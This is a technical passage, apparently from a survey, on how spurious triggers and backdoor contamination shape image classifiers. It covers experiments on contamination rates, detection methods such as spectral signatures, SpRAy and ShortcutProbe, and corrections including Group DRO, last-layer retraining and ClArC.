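Three of the four tasks fit the prediction. Average group accuracy was higher at the lower rate in every task, but worst group accuracy improved by only about 10 points for Squares and 2 for Blond, and it fell for Smiling. A contamination rate of 50% can thus reduce worst group accuracy nearly as much as a rate of 98%. The exception is Camelyon17, where worst group accuracy improved by 33 points. Only one network was trained per data set, so some of these differences, including the reversal for Smiling, may be due to chance.

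Some networks relied almost entirely on the trigger. A network that uses only the trigger gets two of the four groups right, for an average of 50%, and the symmetric networks for Squares and Smiling were barely above that. Yet the Squares network scored 97.5% on its validation set, almost exactly what a network can achieve with the trigger alone. Seven of the eight networks classified every training image correctly, including the few from the rare groups, which they had probably memorised.

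Gender, the trigger in Blond, had the weakest effect of the triggers at p = 98%. Delzer and Bender attribute this to the trigger's complexity, since a network has to combine several facial features to recognise gender, while a watermark or background brightness is easy to detect. Blond hair may also be an easier core feature to learn than a smile or a metastasis, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

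The fifth data set has a natural trigger, the size of an ovarian follicle. The task is to decide whether the follicle is at an early stage or growing, which depends on its layers of cells. Large follicles make up 80% of the growing ones and 17% of the early ones. Large size adds only about 1.6 to the log-odds of "growing", much less than the trigger adds in the artificial layouts, but the uncorrected network still reached only 48.1% on its worst group, compared with an average of 72.5%. The independence assumption is doubtful here because follicles gain both size and cell layers as they mature. The small growing follicles may be the least developed ones and therefore difficult for any classifier.

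### An apparent threshold

Qiu and colleagues varied λ, the probability that their simpler feature agrees with the label, in finer steps. In the notation used here, p = λ and q = 1 − λ. The best classifier that uses only this feature gives a score of magnitude ln(λ/(1 − λ)), or ln(p/q).

Qiu and colleagues measured how many passes a network needed before its output reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. The simpler feature made little difference up to a certain λ, beyond which the number of passes rose suddenly. They offer two possible reasons. The gradient for the simpler feature exceeds the gradient for the core feature only when λ is high enough, and what the network has learned about the simpler feature is harder to undo through training when λ is high.

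The paper's own formulas suggest that the first reason explains little when the two features differ greatly in complexity. For long strings, the gradient for a much simpler parity function exceeds the gradient for the core feature once λ is only slightly above one half.

A sharp rise also does not need a real threshold. As the section on training explained, a well-learned simpler feature multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), which declines smoothly. If training time is inversely proportional to the gradient, it grows by a factor of

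1/(4λ(1 − λ)).

This factor is 1.04 at λ = 0.6, 1.6 at 0.8, 2.8 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.99. On a graph, the curve looks flat and then suddenly steep, although nothing special happens at the bend. Where a reader places the threshold depends partly on the graph's scale and on how long the researcher is willing to train.

The effect also depended on how complex the second feature was. Simpler features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed training.

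These experiments measured training time with unlimited fresh data, and the networks eventually learned the core feature. The results do not directly show how strong a shortcut remains after ordinary training on a fixed data set. The melanoma experiment by Rane and colleagues is closer to that situation, and it found that reliance on the artifact grew with the contamination rate.

### Why no single threshold applies

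The experiments do not give developers a rate below which contamination is harmless, because at least six other factors change how the strength of the shortcut depends on the rate.

**Size and contrast of the trigger.** Yang and colleagues measured the strength of each of their seven patterns by how far it moved the pixel values of an average test image. On CIFAR-10, this distance ranged from 0.84 for the faintest small mark to 23.2 for the strongest noise. The distance correlated strongly with the average spurious score (0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10), though each correlation is based on only seven patterns.

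Yang and colleagues also suggest that networks learn patterns spread across the picture more easily than concentrated ones. Their data don't establish this, because even the weakest noise on CIFAR-10 changed the pixels more than the strongest small mark. Linhardt and colleagues found the opposite for whole-image changes such as blurring. The results may differ because the noise and the corner mark add the same values to every image, whereas blurring changes each digit differently. A constant pattern may be easy to learn whether it is concentrated or spread out.

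**Difficulty of the class.** In the linear model, a noisier core feature moved the crossover from 74% to 4%. This agrees with researchers' common practice of choosing a class that resembles others when they want a visible effect. It also means contamination is likely to be most harmful in difficult tasks such as medical diagnosis, where classifying by content alone leaves more errors that a trigger can remove.

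Two natural triggers studied by Linhardt and colleagues show why p should be reported with the number of triggered images. The grey frame on about 36 of ImageNet's mountain bikes (2.8%) seems to have little effect. The coloured patch is on only 1.5% of the moles in ISIC 2019, but moles make up about half of that collection, so the patch is on roughly 170 training images. The network lost a substantial part of its accuracy when the patch was pasted onto every test image, and the best correction improved accuracy on those images by more than ten percentage points. The patch's higher count is one plausible reason it had a larger effect than the frame despite its lower rate, but the data sets also differ in other respects, and a large patch disturbs a network even without a shortcut.

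**Architecture.** In experiments by Yang and colleagues, fully connected networks learned a small corner mark from fewer than 100 images. A convolutional network needed somewhat more, and the ResNets and VGG16 did not learn it. Yang and colleagues trained the ResNets and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and the other networks on simpler images, so the data may explain part of this difference.

The number of weights did not predict how much a network was affected. Fully connected networks of three sizes behaved alike, as did ResNets of different depths, and VGG16, with 134 million weights, was slightly less affected than ResNet20, with 270,000. Yang and colleagues suspect that networks whose predictions depend on a few pixels are more vulnerable to small marks, but their own test suggests the opposite. When they deleted half of the visible pixels, the fully connected networks still gave the correct digit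 an average probability of about 0.9, higher than the convolutional network did. A simpler explanation is that a fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, and the corner pixels of MNIST are otherwise almost always black.

The choice of optimiser made a smaller difference. Networks trained with Adam were slightly more susceptible than networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

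Pretraining can make both the class and the trigger easier to detect, so its effect on the threshold is hard to predict. The NICO++ experiment used a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, and ten images had a significant effect in more than half of the combinations, so pretraining does not guarantee a high threshold. Estimating its influence fairly would require repeating the sweep with random starting weights.

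Random cropping can lower the effective contamination rate, as the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation showed. Yang and colleagues randomly shifted, cropped and mirrored their CIFAR-10 images, and one to three triggered images were still enough for the strong noise to have an effect. Cropping is more likely to remove a small corner mark than the noise, which may be another reason the ResNets did not learn the mark.

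### Measuring the curve for one set-up

Published thresholds do not transfer, so a tester who needs a threshold has to run a sweep. The number of contaminated images should increase by factors of about three, because the effect can begin with a handful of images and a sweep in equal steps of 10% would miss it. For the MNIST recipe given earlier, with 5,351 training 8s, suitable counts are 0, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. The nonzero counts correspond to rates from 0.06% to 93%. With five random seeds per count, the sweep takes 45 training runs of a very small network.

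Each larger set of marked images should contain the smaller ones, to minimize noise from the choice of images. The attack success rate shows when the classifier's answers begin to change, and the spurious score shows weaker effects before then. Clean accuracy on the contaminated class is worth recording at the highest numbers of marked images, where the classifier may become less likely to assign unmarked images to the class because they lack the trigger.

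The tester also has to define the threshold in advance, for example as the lowest count at which the attack success rate exceeds that of the clean networks by ten percentage points in all five runs. A different cut-off will give a different threshold, so the full curve is more useful than the single number.

To find out whether the count or the rate matters more, the tester can repeat part of the sweep with a smaller class. Marking 100 of 5,000 images and then 100 of 1,000 keeps the count the same but raises p from 2% to 10%. But removing images makes the class harder to learn, so the smaller class needs its own clean comparison networks.

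## Finding the contaminated images when the trigger is unknown

The measurements described so far compare images with and without a known trigger. A developer who has gathered photographs from the web usually doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. The developer can look for training images that stand out from the rest of their class. This can work very well for label-flipping backdoors, but Anders and colleagues found that it failed when the labels were correct.

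They used the two versions of CIFAR-10 described earlier. One has a grey patch on 25% of the airplane images, and the other has the same patch on 10% of all images, which are relabelled "airplane". They trained a small convolutional network on each version and ranked the images with an outlier test called spectral signatures. They measured the ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random patched image ranks above a random unpatched one. The AUC was 1.0 when the patched images were relabelled and barely above 0.5, or chance, when they were correctly labelled.

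### Spectral signatures

The test comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It has five steps, and the tester repeats steps 2 to 4 for every label:

1. Train one network on all the suspect data.
2. Run all training images with the chosen label through it, and record the activations aᵢ of each image i at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average ā of these activations, and find the direction v along which the results vary most.
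4. Give each image the outlier score ((aᵢ − ā) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images of each label, then train one new network on all the remaining data.

The test works if the triggered images form a cluster far from the others. Let ε be their share of the images with this label, and σ² the largest variance of either group in any direction. For ε below one half, Tran and colleagues proved that some cut-off misplaces less than a share ε of each group if the squared distance between the group averages is at least

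6σ²/ε.

The proof requires the averages to be at least 4.9σ apart at ε = 25% and almost 11σ apart at ε = 5%. The method may still work at smaller distances.

A frog relabelled "airplane" can plausibly end up far from the other images with that label, because the network must respond strongly to the patch to fit the label. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the cat class, the largest singular value, which measures variation along the direction of greatest variation, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. If the marked image is a correctly labelled airplane, the network can classify it by its real content, so fitting the label depends less on the patch and the image stays among the other airplanes. The direction of greatest variation might then separate airplanes in the sky from airplanes on a runway.

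Anders and colleagues give essentially this explanation, but their experiment does not separate it from other possible explanations. They do not report how often the patch caused either network to predict "airplane". If the network trained on correct labels hardly learned the patch, there was little for the test to detect in its activations. The share of patched images also differs between the two versions, at 25% of the class in one and roughly 5,000 of 9,500 images labelled "airplane" in the other.

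That share affects the ranking. Suppose the triggered and untriggered images form two tight clusters a distance Δ apart along v. The class average lies closer to the larger cluster, so triggered images are (1 − p)Δ away from it and untriggered ones pΔ. At p = 25%, the triggered images get the higher scores. At 50% the scores are equal, and at 70%, as in the MNIST experiment, the unmarked images look like the outliers. Removing them would delete the images that force the network to learn shapes. By this reasoning, the relabelled images, at about 53% of their class, should not have ranked first, so the perfect AUC is surprising. It is safer to plot (aᵢ − ā) · v without squaring it and look for two separate humps. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on backdoor defence, uses this unsquared score but flags only images far above the average. The sign of v is arbitrary, so a tester should check both ends.

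In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues ran a more informative test on CIFAR-10 because they also measured whether each trigger worked. They removed the images that spectral signatures flagged, retrained the model, and measured the attack success rate again.

| Labels of triggered images | Reported rate | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
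| Changed, set-up 1 | 1.5% | 88% | 74% |
| Changed, set-up 2 | 5% | 96% | 95% |
| Changed, set-up 3 | 1.5% | 50% | 10% |
| Changed, set-up 4 | 5% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct, set-up 7 | 5% | 26% | 9% |
| Correct, set-up 8 | 10% | 51% | 25% |

(Set-ups 5 and 6 also altered the images to make their real content harder to learn. The paper defines its rates as shares of the training set, but 10% of CIFAR-10 would be an entire class, so for correct labels they are probably shares of the class.)

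Spectral signatures clearly found some of the correctly labelled images but did poorly on three of the four relabelled sets, so whether the labels are correct does not alone determine whether detection succeeds. The chance-level AUC is still a good reason not to trust a clean result from this test.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

A late layer's activations reflect much that has no bearing on the chosen class, such as the colour of the sky. Heatmaps are more selective, because they show what counted towards the class score. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who discovered the horse pictures with the copyright tag, developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group heatmaps automatically. Anders and colleagues extended it to data sets with many classes. For one class, it works as follows:

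1. **Heatmaps.** Compute a heatmap hᵢ for every image of the class, for example with layer-wise relevance propagation. Shrinking the heatmaps saves time and can make the result more robust.
2. **Similarity graph.** Connect each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the strength of a connection, sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / (2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. Unconnected pairs get zero.
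3. **Spectral embedding.** Put the strengths in a matrix S and its row sums on the diagonal of a matrix D. Compute L = I − D⁻¹S and take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The i-th entries of these eigenvectors are the new coordinates of image i. If the graph consists of several disconnected pieces, all images in one piece land on the same point.
4. **Clusters.** Apply an ordinary clustering method to the new coordinates, using several different numbers of clusters.
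5. **Separability score.** For each clustering, compare the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, and average the results. Classes with high scores come first in the queue for inspection.
6. **Human inspection.** Look at the images and heatmaps in the most isolated clusters and decide what they have in common.

For Colored MNIST, each network was trained with 20% of one digit's images coloured. The separability score was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. It was close to zero for the digit 8, although that network misclassified many coloured digits as 8s. SpRAy therefore missed a trigger that the network had learned. For the digit 1, the score was high but the network made comparatively few errors.

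For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues ranked all 1,000 classes by the separability score of a VGG16 network, then searched by hand for suspicious features in the 20 highest classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. The score predicted well which of the top 20 classes had such a feature, but it was nearly useless in the other two groups, and even the lowest-scoring classes occasionally had one. The score can therefore help researchers choose which classes to inspect, but it cannot rule out a suspicious feature. The check is informal because the reference labels were the researchers' own judgements.

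The clusters led the researchers to a watermark on garbage trucks, mannequins in the "stole" class, both marks on the cartons and the grey frame around mountain bikes. In the "laptop" class they found many renderings of the same laptop from the same angle. The shortcut in the "swimming trunks" class was harder to find. The two most isolated of its 32 clusters contained good examples of the class, and only the third showed what they considered a shortcut, men's upper bodies. This class also separated best when they used attributions at an intermediate layer instead of the pixels. Someone who inspected only the top cluster, or only pixel heatmaps, would probably have missed the shortcut.

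A feature that produces a cluster may still have little effect on the classifier. When Anders and colleagues pasted the garbage-truck watermark onto every validation image, accuracy hardly changed. They used the cluster labels as a starting point for removing triggers, but Delzer and Bender had trouble getting usable group labels this way.

### A search through all of ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, also looked for directions of variation within a class, but they first weighted each activation by its effect on the class score. Let φ(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer, and w the weights that turn them into the score for the class. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives

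ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x),

whose entries add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues computed the main directions of variation of ψ over the training images of the class. The score then splits exactly into one contribution per direction, so a direction that varies a lot without affecting the score contributes nothing.

A researcher reviewed ten directions for each class. For each direction, the researcher saw heatmaps, the five training images where it was strongest, and a synthetic image made by changing a plain grey picture to increase the direction's contribution. Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

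ImageNet's hummingbird class is close to a textbook example of a contaminated class. A bird feeder is visible in 15% of its training images, and part of one in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four different ImageNet networks classified them as hummingbirds. They did so even when a bee was sitting on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Images of graffiti were misclassified as "freight car" in the same way.

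Such photographs are better evidence than a heatmap because they show the mistake itself. But the researchers selected them for being misclassified, so they do not show how often the mistake happens. The search also required a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels, since synthetic images from ordinary networks look like noise. That network's ImageNet accuracy was only 57.4%, though many of the features it revealed also caused errors in much more accurate networks.

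### Triggers and natural features

The bird feeders work like a backdoor even though nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels, and the trained network became more likely to predict "cat" when they put a hat on something else. Each altered training image is a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make the network predict "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

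Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that a detector with no knowledge of the attacker cannot work against every possible backdoor, unless the data can take only very few values.

Each existing defence therefore depends on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each can fail. Spectral signatures require triggered images to separate from the others in the network's activations, which an attacker who knows about the test can prevent. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, which is false for a hat. Some assume that triggered images do not help the network classify clean ones, which is doubtful for a contaminated class with correct labels because every triggered image is also a valid example. Certified defences guarantee that a limited number of altered images cannot change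 the result, but they need common features to be enough for good accuracy, and many useful features are rare.

Defenders can reply that an assumption only has to hold in the case at hand. Pichler and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, and that successful methods exist. This argument is stronger for accidental triggers, because no attacker is adapting them to evade a test.

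Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one first. To define strength, let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature after training on k other images that have it. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The strength is the gain from one more such image:

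s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

They estimated this without knowing the feature by training 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For every image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the image's margin from which training images were included. Then they searched for the group of training images that raise each other's margins the most. On the two sets with plain triggers and correct labels, the scores had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.96. Removing the 10% of images with the highest scores and retraining reduced the attack success rate from 26% and 51% to below 4%, while clean accuracy fell from about 87% to 84–85%.

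These are the best detection results here for correctly labelled triggers, but each experiment used 16 graphics processors for about a day, even with a network that trains in 40 seconds. The assumption can also fail when there are too many triggered images. In one relabelled set, each random half contained so many triggered images that adding another made no difference, and the AUC of the estimated strength fell to 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99. A heavily contaminated class could escape detection in the same way.

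### Using the network's mistakes

Two newer methods start from errors on held-out images. They need ordinary class labels but no information about which images contain a trigger.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, leave the network's weights unchanged. For each class, they cut patches from the images that the network assigns to it. They split the patches' activations into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each patch as a sum of concepts with no negative amounts. Then they take each misclassified image, with activations a and loss L, and move the activations a step towards the correct answer:

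a′ = a − d∇L,

where d is the step size. If the network relies on a trigger, this step should add the trigger's concept to images of the class that the network missed, and remove it from images of other classes that the network wrongly included. Let E_FN be the share of missed images in which the concept appears, minus the share in which it disappears. Let E_FP be the share of wrongly included images in which it disappears, minus the share in which it appears. The concept's bias score is

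S = (E_FN + E_FP) / 2.

Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with S above 0.55 as biased, and test the result by deleting them from the activations of new images.

*ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), looks for a small set of directions in the last hidden layer that explains both right and wrong answers. The researchers take held-out images that either belong to class y or tend to be mistaken for y by the network. They learn a matrix A and project each image's activations onto the span of its few columns, using A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. Training adjusts A so that the network answers y from the projection alone, while keeping the projection close to the original activations. What the projection keeps is a candidate shortcut, since images of different classes share it. They then retrain only the last layer so that it classifies the full activations correctly but does badly on the projections.

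| Method | Data set | Worst group accuracy before | Worst group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitry and colleagues | Landbirds and waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% |
| Vitry and colleagues | CelebA, blond hair | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Vitry and colleagues | Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 15.0% to 30.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Landbirds and waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | CelebA, blond hair | 45.6% | 83.4% |
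| Zheng and colleagues | CheXpert, chest X-rays | 22.0% | 75.0% |

The two methods started from different networks, so their results are not directly comparable. The range for Colored MNIST covers three kinds of held-out set.

Higher accuracy does not prove that a method found the right feature. As a control, Vitry and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen concepts. This gave 43.7% on the bird photographs, so the choice of concepts clearly mattered there. On CelebA it gave 45.4%, with an uncertainty of 17.9 points, which is too wide to tell whether the choice mattered. Zheng and colleagues found that even randomly chosen directions improved worst-group accuracy on the X-rays, so part of their gain comes from the retraining itself. Their method also produces directions in activation space, which are harder for a person to inspect than a set of image patches.

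Both methods have a more basic problem when only one class is contaminated, because they learn from images of other classes that the network misclassifies as the contaminated one. If q is zero and the held-out images come from the same source, none of those images contains the trigger. E_FP for the trigger's concept should then be near zero, and because E_FN cannot exceed 1, S cannot rise much above 0.5. The trigger would stay below the 0.55 threshold however strongly the network relied on it. Held-out images from another source might help if the trigger appears in other classes there. Otherwise, the methods that examine one class at a time are the better choice, since they need only triggered and untriggered images within that class.

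### What a person still has to decide

Neuhaus and colleagues call a feature correlated if it often appears with a class without implying it, spurious if the network also associates it with the class, and harmful if it is enough on its own to make the network predict the class. Experiments can largely settle which term fits a candidate feature. Researchers can paste the feature onto images of other classes and measure the attack success rate, using a clean network as a control.

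Whether the network should use the feature depends on what the label is supposed to mean. One of the concepts that Vitry and colleagues' method flagged as biased for "not blond" has patches that show only dark hair. Dark hair should count against "blond", but the concept may also include something about hair length or style that goes with gender. Deleting it could therefore remove a shortcut, part of the core feature, or both. The laptop renderings are ambiguous in another way. Each one does show a laptop, and the fault, if there is one, is that the class contains so many near-copies.

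Some images can be labelled correctly only from their surroundings. When Neuhaus and colleagues suppressed the spurious features they had found, their network's ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Some of the new errors were in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where cropping often leaves the object outside the test image. The network had been classifying those images correctly from the surroundings alone. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the loss of these correct answers an improvement, but someone sorting sports photographs might reasonably prefer to keep them.

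## Removing the shortcut when triggered images are labelled

Developers can label the training images that carry the trigger by using a saved list, clustering or checking by hand. They can then use these labels to change the training data, how much each group of images counts in training, or how the network represents the trigger internally. Repairing the data is the most direct approach, but it usually requires more training and sometimes a new network. Correcting the internal representation takes less computation and can work on a trained network, but it depends on finding the right direction in the network's activations.

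### Repairing the data

The simplest repair is to delete the triggered images and train a new network. If 25% of the CIFAR-10 airplanes have a patch, this removes 1,250 airplane images and leaves 3,750. Anders and colleagues point out that the deleted images also contain useful content, which matters most when data are scarce. Continuing to train the old network on the remaining images may not help, because if none of them has the trigger, the loss does little to change how the network responds to the trigger.

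Deletion also requires labels on almost all the triggered images. If a labeller misses 1% of the patched airplanes, 12 or 13 remain in the data and the patch still predicts the class perfectly. Experiments with rare triggers have found measurable effects from even fewer images.

The alternative is to keep every image and paste the trigger onto images from other classes until it is equally common in every class. When q equals p, the trigger's presence or absence gives no information about the class. For the airplanes, this means pasting the patch onto 11,250 of the 45,000 other images. If q exceeds p, a visible trigger becomes evidence against the contaminated class, as when p is 20% and q is 50%.

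Anders and colleagues tested this repair on Colored MNIST. They took networks trained with 20% of one digit's images coloured and continued training them with 20% of every digit's images coloured. Afterwards, all the networks did nearly as well on coloured images as on ordinary ones, including some that had previously scored only about 10% on coloured images.

The results on ImageNet were less consistent. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on 100 classes for ten passes and compared it with a network that had the same extra training without added triggers. The repair clearly improved accuracy on triggered images for the Chinese watermark on cartons and for a cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, though only to about 50% for the jigsaw pattern. It made little or no difference for the garbage-truck watermark, the small web address or the rounded picture corners, which had barely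 affected the network before the repair.

This repair requires a realistic way to add the trigger. That is easy for a watermark but hard for a mannequin's head, which looks different in every picture.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, leaves the images alone and changes the training goal. In standard training, a group with 1% of the images contributes only 1% of the average loss. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

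minimise max_g (1/n_g) Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over θ,

where the sum covers the n_g images in group g. As Delzer and Bender explain, training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable. The common algorithm therefore updates the network on all groups but gives more weight to those that have recently had high losses.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the rare images. Their training loss then falls to almost zero, so the algorithm no longer favours them, even if new images from the same group are still misclassified. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights, and training often has to stop early. An optional adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen by the developer. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group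 of 392. The added term has no gradient, but it raises the small group's loss more and so increases that group's weight.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives the trigger too much weight in its final decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on images of landbirds and waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst group was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network could recognise the birds but relied on the background when it was available.

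DFR has two stages. The developer first trains the whole network in the standard way, then discards its last layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. If z is the vector of features that the rest of the network extracts from an image, the second stage minimises

(1/n) Σ L(Wz + b, y) + λ‖W‖₁

over the new weights W and constants b. This is ordinary logistic regression. The last term is the sum of the absolute weights, and it encourages the classifier to ignore features it does not need. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They recommend held-out images for this stage because reusing training images worked considerably less well.

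| Method | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Blond hair, worst group | Blond hair, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. DFR roughly matched Group DRO, although it used group labels only for the validation images. Both methods lost a few points of average accuracy, as expected when the background or the person's gender predicts the label in most of the data.

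These results also qualify the earlier evidence of extreme simplicity bias. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with an easy digit above a harder picture. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, accuracy fell to 0% on the worst group of mismatched images. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature when the picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing. This worked much less well for pictures of cars and trucks, unless the digit disagreed with the label in at least 1% of the training images.

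DFR cannot recover information that does not reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They instead trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

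The balanced set can also become very small. In Delzer and Bender's data sets, a balanced set of four groups contains 32 training images or eight validation images, while the last layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features per image.

### When one group is empty

In a ten-class task with one contaminated class and q = 0, nine of the 20 groups are empty. In this case, neither Group DRO nor DFR can remove the shortcut.

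Group DRO cannot compute a loss for an empty group, so it takes the maximum over only the groups that have images. The rule "trigger, therefore class A" is correct in all of those groups, so no choice of weights can penalise it. DFR has to reduce every group to the size of the smallest, which is zero, so no images would remain. A developer could leave out the empty groups and balance the rest, but every image with the trigger would still belong to class A.

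The bird experiment with perfectly matching backgrounds is consistent with this. It showed that a network can learn the core feature without seeing any mismatched images, but retraining the last layer to favour that feature still requires some.

If the trigger can be pasted into images, the developer can fill the empty groups artificially. DFR then needs only a small balanced set with pasted triggers, and it leaves most of the network unchanged. The other option is a method based on concept activation vectors, which needs triggered and untriggered images of only one class.

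### Finding the trigger's direction

Dreyer and colleagues compute a concept activation vector for the trigger from the contaminated class's training images. They run these images through the network and, for each filter in the last convolutional layer, keep only the largest value in the grid it produces. They then compare these values between the images with the trigger (t = 1) and those without it (t = 0). Using a single class prevents the vector from also describing the difference between classes, as it would if the triggered images were all melanomas and the others were mostly moles.

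Researchers originally trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets and used its weights as the vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that this can give the wrong direction, because training finds the combination of activations that best separates the sets, which may include activations that the trigger does not affect. (Delzer and Bender cite a 2025 version of the paper, which includes correction methods newer than the original.)

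Suppose a layer has two units and the trigger raises the first by 1 without changing the second, so that its true direction is (1, 0). Both units also vary from image to image with variance 1, perhaps because of lighting, and their variations have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier multiplies the true direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives weights proportional to

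(1, −0.8).

The second unit contains no information about the trigger, but subtracting it cancels much of the noise in the first, which makes the trigger easier to detect. However, the resulting direction is about 39 degrees away from the direction of the trigger's effect on the network.

The alternative asks how each activation changes with the trigger label. For activations a and labels t, it is

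h = cov(a, t) / var(t).

When t is 0 or 1, this is the average activation with the trigger minus the average without it. In the example it gives (1, 0), apart from sampling error. Pahde and colleagues call the result a pattern-based vector, and Dreyer and colleagues call it a signal vector.

Tests with artificial triggers confirm the advantage of covariance-based vectors, because researchers can add the trigger to an image and measure how the activations change. Dreyer and colleagues compared vectors with the average change using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On VGG-16, the similarity was above 0.9 for covariance-based vectors and below 0.6 for vectors from classifiers. In their three experiments with artificial triggers, heatmaps for both kinds of vector highlighted the trigger, so a convincing heatmap does not show that a vector points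 in the right direction.

A wrong direction can also distort TCAV, which measures how often a step towards the trigger raises the class score. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional classifier whose output does not depend on the trigger. The covariance-based vector correctly showed no sensitivity, but with a classifier-based vector the apparent sensitivity depended on the direction of unrelated noise.

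The covariance-based vector still depends on which two sets are compared, because it includes everything that differs on average between them. When the rounded corners always appear with the same blue stole, the vector will describe both.

### Projecting the trigger out

Anders and colleagues developed two corrections that use such a vector, under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The projective version, P-ClArC, gives every image the activation level along the trigger's direction that is typical of an image without the trigger. Let v be the vector scaled to length 1 and z the average activations of the contaminated class's untriggered images. The corrected activations are

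a′ = a − v(v · (a − z)).

For example, suppose a layer has three units. The untriggered images have average activations z = (2, 1, 3), and the triggered images average (5, 5, 3). The difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new image has activations a = (6, 4, 1).

1. Subtract the reference point: a − z = (4, 3, −2).
2. Measure the result along the trigger's direction: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8.
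3. Turn this amount back into a vector: 4.8v = (2.88, 3.84, 0).
4. Subtract it from the activations: a′ = (3.12, 0.16, 1).

If the contaminated class's score is twice the first unit plus the second minus the third, it falls from 15 to 5.4. The third unit is unchanged because the trigger's direction does not involve it. The correction inserts one fixed layer into the network and needs no training.

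The augmentative version, A-ClArC, uses the same formula but takes z from the triggered images, so it adds the trigger to activations instead of removing it. For example, an image at (2, 1, 3) moves to (5, 5, 3). The developer then continues training the later layers, which can no longer use the trigger to distinguish the classes. This is like pasting the trigger onto images of other classes, but it changes the activations instead of the images, so it also works for triggers that are hard to paste. The earlier layers have to stay frozen, because otherwise the network could learn to represent the trigger in a different direction.

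The best layer for the correction depends on the trigger. Anders and colleagues got the best results at the input for the jigsaw pattern and in a deep layer for mannequin heads. However, they simulated the trigger in these tests by adding the same vector they used for the correction. High accuracy therefore showed only that the network ignored the vector, so they had to use heatmaps to judge whether the vector represented the real trigger.

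### Penalising sensitivity to the trigger

The third ClArC method, Right Reason ClArC or RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and trains the network to stop responding to the trigger's direction. Dreyer and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

L_total = L + λ(∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · h)².

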